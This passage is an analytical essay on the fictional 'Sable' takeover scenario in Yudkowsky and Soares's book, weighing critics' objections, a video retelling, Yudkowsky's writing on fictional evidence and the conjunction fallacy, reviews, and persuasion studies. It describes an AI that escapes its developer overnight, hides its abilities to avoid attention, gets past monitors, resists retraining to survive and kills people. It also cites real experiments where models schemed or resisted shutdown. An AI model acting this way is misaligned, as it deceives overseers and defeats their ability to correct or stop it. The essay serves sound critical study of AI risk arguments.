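Another commenter replied that the jump isn't so unusual. Galvanic's engineers combine three technical advances in Sable, and the commenter thought one could describe the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in much the same way. The commenter estimated that Sable's world is stranger than about 80% of the futures that current trends suggest, but said it needs no magic. The commenter also corrected Collier's claim that Sable invents its own non-human way of reasoning, since the engineers had built one in. Collier accepted the correction but pointed to a later page, where Sable develops a further language that Galvanic's alarm doesn't recognize.

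Collier and the authors are partly measuring different periods. Sable takes three years after its escape to become a superintelligence, which is slow compared with what Yudkowsky and Soares think possible, and people have that long to fight back. But it takes only one night to go from an AI that Galvanic can control to one that it can't. Collier's objection is about that night, which determines whether people could have learned enough from weaker systems beforehand. Harms's point about self-improvement doesn't answer that objection.

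He also answered that humanity gets only one try even if progress is gradual. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid. People would learn a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks practice makes the real attempt safe, but it doesn't show that the attempt must fail. Harms agreed with Collier that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

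In the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares sketched a gradual opening that would have answered Collier's objection more directly, because it contains no sudden jump. But they gave it only a few sentences. A full version would have to explain why people had learned too little from years of finding and patching misbehavior by that Tuesday.

Collier later described her contrast with *AI 2027* differently. She wrote that humanity fails there "for pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons", and not because nobody in its position could have succeeded. The difference is smaller than she suggests, since Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Galvanic could have stopped. The two stories differ more on what else might have worked. *AI 2027* has a second ending, which Harms finds unrealistic, in which the developers slow down and people survive. The book has no happy ending once Sable has escaped.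 Collier said she would accept the claim that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of death. That is enough to justify caution, but she thinks that without certainty, people have to weigh risks and consider how other advanced AIs might help.

### A retelling with fewer breakthroughs

The video version of the story partly tests how much the plot depends on Sable's unusual design. AI in Context, the video project of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had 40 minutes for both the story and the book's core arguments, so it cut or simplified several plot points. It also made Sable more like current language models. In the video, Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, while in the book it is one mind spread over 200,000 processors. The video's Sable also retrains itself directly, without having to influence Galvanic's training. The makers say they don't doubt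 that the book's version is realistic, but they wanted to show that a risky scenario may not need "major architectural breakthroughs". None of the eight key changes they list concerns the ending.

The retelling supports the authors' claim that the details are replaceable, but like the original story, it is only as credible as the reasoning behind it. The changes also have a drawback. The AI now reasons in text that its developers can read, so it needs some other way to get past the monitors.

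80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the video, pairs elements of the story with real findings. It cites the results of OpenAI's o1 model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI as a case of a single run that yielded huge progress. It also cites experiments in which models schemed or resisted being shut down. These examples make Sable's individual traits more believable, including the jump that Collier questions. But researchers found these traits in different systems, and Sable has them all at once and to a far greater degree.

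AI in Context's video also changes a detail about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In the book, Sable could prove it on its first night but holds back, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". This shows readers how capable Sable is and how well it hides. AI in Context says it made the change for simplicity and to keep its Sable closer to current systems. The takeover doesn't depend on this detail, since Sable never uses the proof.

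## What fiction adds to the argument, and how readers took it

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the Sable story on the grounds that stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot" and that it is worth trying to imagine concretely how the future might go. They make this case in the book's online resources, on the page introducing Part II, where they also warn readers not to get "too fixated on one particular narrative".

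The first half of this defense is about persuasion, and it would hold just as well for a false story. A novel about a kind superintelligence could be compelling too. The second half is about understanding. Chapter 6 expects an AI to use technology no one has imagined, which gives readers nothing to picture. Readers who can't see how software without a body could hurt anyone may stop following the argument there, and the story shows them one way it could happen.

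### What Yudkowsky wrote about fiction in 2007

Yudkowsky had once been much warier of stories. In October 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, which may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robots but would be less fun to watch.

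A story also can't express uncertainty. Yudkowsky parodied one that tries, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real author has to pick one weapon. Yudkowsky thought that once readers have a film in mind, they ask who would win the war against the robots and forget to ask what kinds of minds people could build. Fiction had misled him too. In a discussion of brain implants, he indignantly explained that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had been "crippled", and then remembered that the character had never existed.

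The Sable story avoids some of these faults. Humanity loses, and the AI wins mostly by hiding and recruiting helpers, so the story may displace the robot armies many readers already imagine. It also comes after six chapters of argument, whereas Yudkowsky was objecting to people who start from a film. But the story still describes only one possible future, and Yudkowsky and Soares slowed its plot for a storytelling reason, because a faster one would have seemed less believable.

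A month earlier, Yudkowsky (2007) had warned in *Burdensome Details* that extra detail can make a scenario sound more plausible while making it less probable. He advised readers to question each detail separately. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China breaks a treaty, for example, readers should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. He also warned that evidence for one part of a story is not evidence for the whole story. By that standard, the reasons in Part I for expecting an AI to have strange goals don't support the plague in Part II. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they don't claim that the plague is likely.

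### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The post relies on experiments by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published them in 1983 as *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They were studying the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In July 1982, they tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. In April 1982, they had tested 245 students in Canada the same way, with questions about a flood. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's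 estimates, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Sharp rise in oil prices and the same drop: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

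Each time, the group with the longer description gave the higher estimate, although that description was necessarily less probable. The estimate for Poland more than tripled. In a companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asked readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction, and a reader of Part II could reasonably ask him the same question.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way of judging how probable it is. One reason is that people overestimate a plan's chances when each step looks likely, and underestimate the chances of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Readers may therefore overestimate Sable's chances because they don't think of all the small accidents that could expose it. But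 extinction could also come about in many ways, so people who hear only the abstract claim may underestimate its probability.

### Does it help to call the story an illustration?

The authors' statement that the story isn't a prediction answers the charge that they claim to know the future, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's 2007 posts. He was writing about people who already knew that films were not forecasts. He wrote, "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available", and argued that people then reason from it as if it were a case from history. A disclaimer can't prevent this mistake, because the people who make it would agree that the story isn't a prediction.

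Readers of *Burdensome Details* offered two better defenses of scenarios. One wrote that detailed stories usually mean "something like this will happen", and that *Frankenstein* conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who wouldn't grasp it in the abstract. This reader admitted that some people would mistake the details for the claim. Another suggested that the forecasters might have been sensible. If nobody had thought of an invasion of Poland until the question mentioned it, the group that saw the question had learned of a cause the other group didn't know about. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, also dispute that such answers are usually mistakes.

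The second defense suits the Sable story well. A reader who had not thought of any way for an AI to win has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk after learning of one. But once they know a route exists, the spies, the fraud and the delayed cancers should not raise that estimate any further, however well they fit together.

Tversky and Kahneman found that changing how they asked a question could greatly reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked about 100 men instead of percentages, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. This suggests that readers would judge the Sable story better if they estimated its steps one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage something like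 this online, where they discuss their choices separately, but the book itself mostly presents a continuous story.

### What reviewers made of it

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* comes closest to praising the story. The reviewer calls it a "sci-fi parable" and recommends the book to readers who mainly doubt that an AI could defeat humanity. The reviewer had never doubted this, having watched small children fail to trick their parents because the children don't know what gives them away. The reviewer was unsure whether developers can shape what an AI wants, and remained unsure after reading the book. The review also describes Sable as superintelligent when it releases the virus, so even this knowledgeable reader missed the point that a weaker AI could win.

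Others disliked the fiction. The headline material of The Spectator's review calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi", and the reviewer compares its parables to "a school play about road safety". The reviewer also says the book skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail. Part II shows Galvanic's safeguards failing, but the reviewer evidently didn't count that as an explanation. This is fair, because one failure in a story doesn't show that safeguards would always fail.

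Transformer's *Book Review* objects mostly to the style. The reviewer thinks the "fantasy-novel flourishes" make the authors seem less competent, which matters because they demand such drastic policies. The storytelling worked less well than the plain argument for this reviewer, who admired the passage in chapter 6 on why nobody can predict how a superintelligence would attack and wanted much more of the growing evidence from real AI systems.

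Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" where it needed extraordinary evidence, a complaint close to the one in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The review is about the whole book and never mentions Sable, but it argues that a real AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react in ways even a superintelligence couldn't predict. That argument applies to the story because an author decides how everyone in a novel or scenario reacts.

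The most useful response, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, came from someone fairly new to the subject. The reviewer has a background in social science and national security, which makes them similar to the advisers MIRI hoped to reach. They had thought of extinction by AI as exotic and far-fetched. The book moved them toward worrying about it but "definitely did not convince" them. They enjoyed reading it, though they found the parables distracting and thought it was best when it gave facts about real AI systems.

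This reviewer used Part II to work out what the authors were assuming. Part I had persuaded them that an AI's desires would be unpredictable, but Sable plainly wants to survive, and they couldn't find an argument for why it would. They inferred from the plot that the authors identify an AI with its weights and expect its copies to cooperate. The reviewer doubted both assumptions, pointing out that identical twins share their DNA but don't automatically work together. They also noticed that an AI desperate to avoid retraining might have to attack early, while it was still likely to lose, which would give people a warning, although they might ignore it.

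This supports the authors' claim that imagining the future concretely is valuable. The story made their assumptions specific enough for a newcomer to question, which a more abstract chapter might not have done. It helped the reviewer understand the argument better but did not persuade them.

Published reviews are not a representative sample of readers' opinions, because editors choose professional reviewers and other people tend to write reviews when they have strong opinions. Even the semi-outsider found the book through another review and posted on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky created.

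### Experiments on stories and arguments

The obvious way to test the story's effect would be to give one group the whole book and another the book without chapters 7 to 9, then compare how much their views change. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or any controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that compares how an AI takeover story and plain argument affect general readers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest, with a survey of 111 AI experts. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid and emotional near-future scenario. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.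 Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant differences between the texts. Only 87 experts got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could reliably detect only a large difference. Experts may also be harder to persuade than the general public.

Warnings can change minds without a story. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, and found a substantial shift in their views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after Soares spoke about the book at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who knew a little about the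 subject, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

Arguments don't always have this effect. In 2024, AI Impacts showed each participant one of eleven short texts, including a control, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. In the first survey, people were much more likely to lower their estimate of the danger than to raise it.

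Some evidence suggests that concrete stories make a risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies, in one experiment on science funding (1,007 people) and another on satellite cybersecurity (894 people). Compared with reading an expert's short scenario on the same topic, writing a story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. These moderate effects are on how close a risk feels, which is different from how likely people think it is. Participants were also characters in their own stories, unlike readers of the book's story about Sable.

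In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues recommend vivid stories, ideally about identifiable victims. They compared stories about one person with stories about groups harmed by AI, using examples such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. They didn't test whether a story works better than an argument. They note that extinction is a hard case for their advice because it could affect billions of people at once.

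The topic of extinction may be a greater obstacle for MIRI than the use of fiction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The study suggests that people struggle with extinction partly because they can't relate it to themselves. MIRI can't just switch to writing about jobs, because the ban it wants depends on people believing the claim about extinction. A concrete story might make that claim easier to relate to, but the Sable chapters are mostly about what happens to humanity as a whole.
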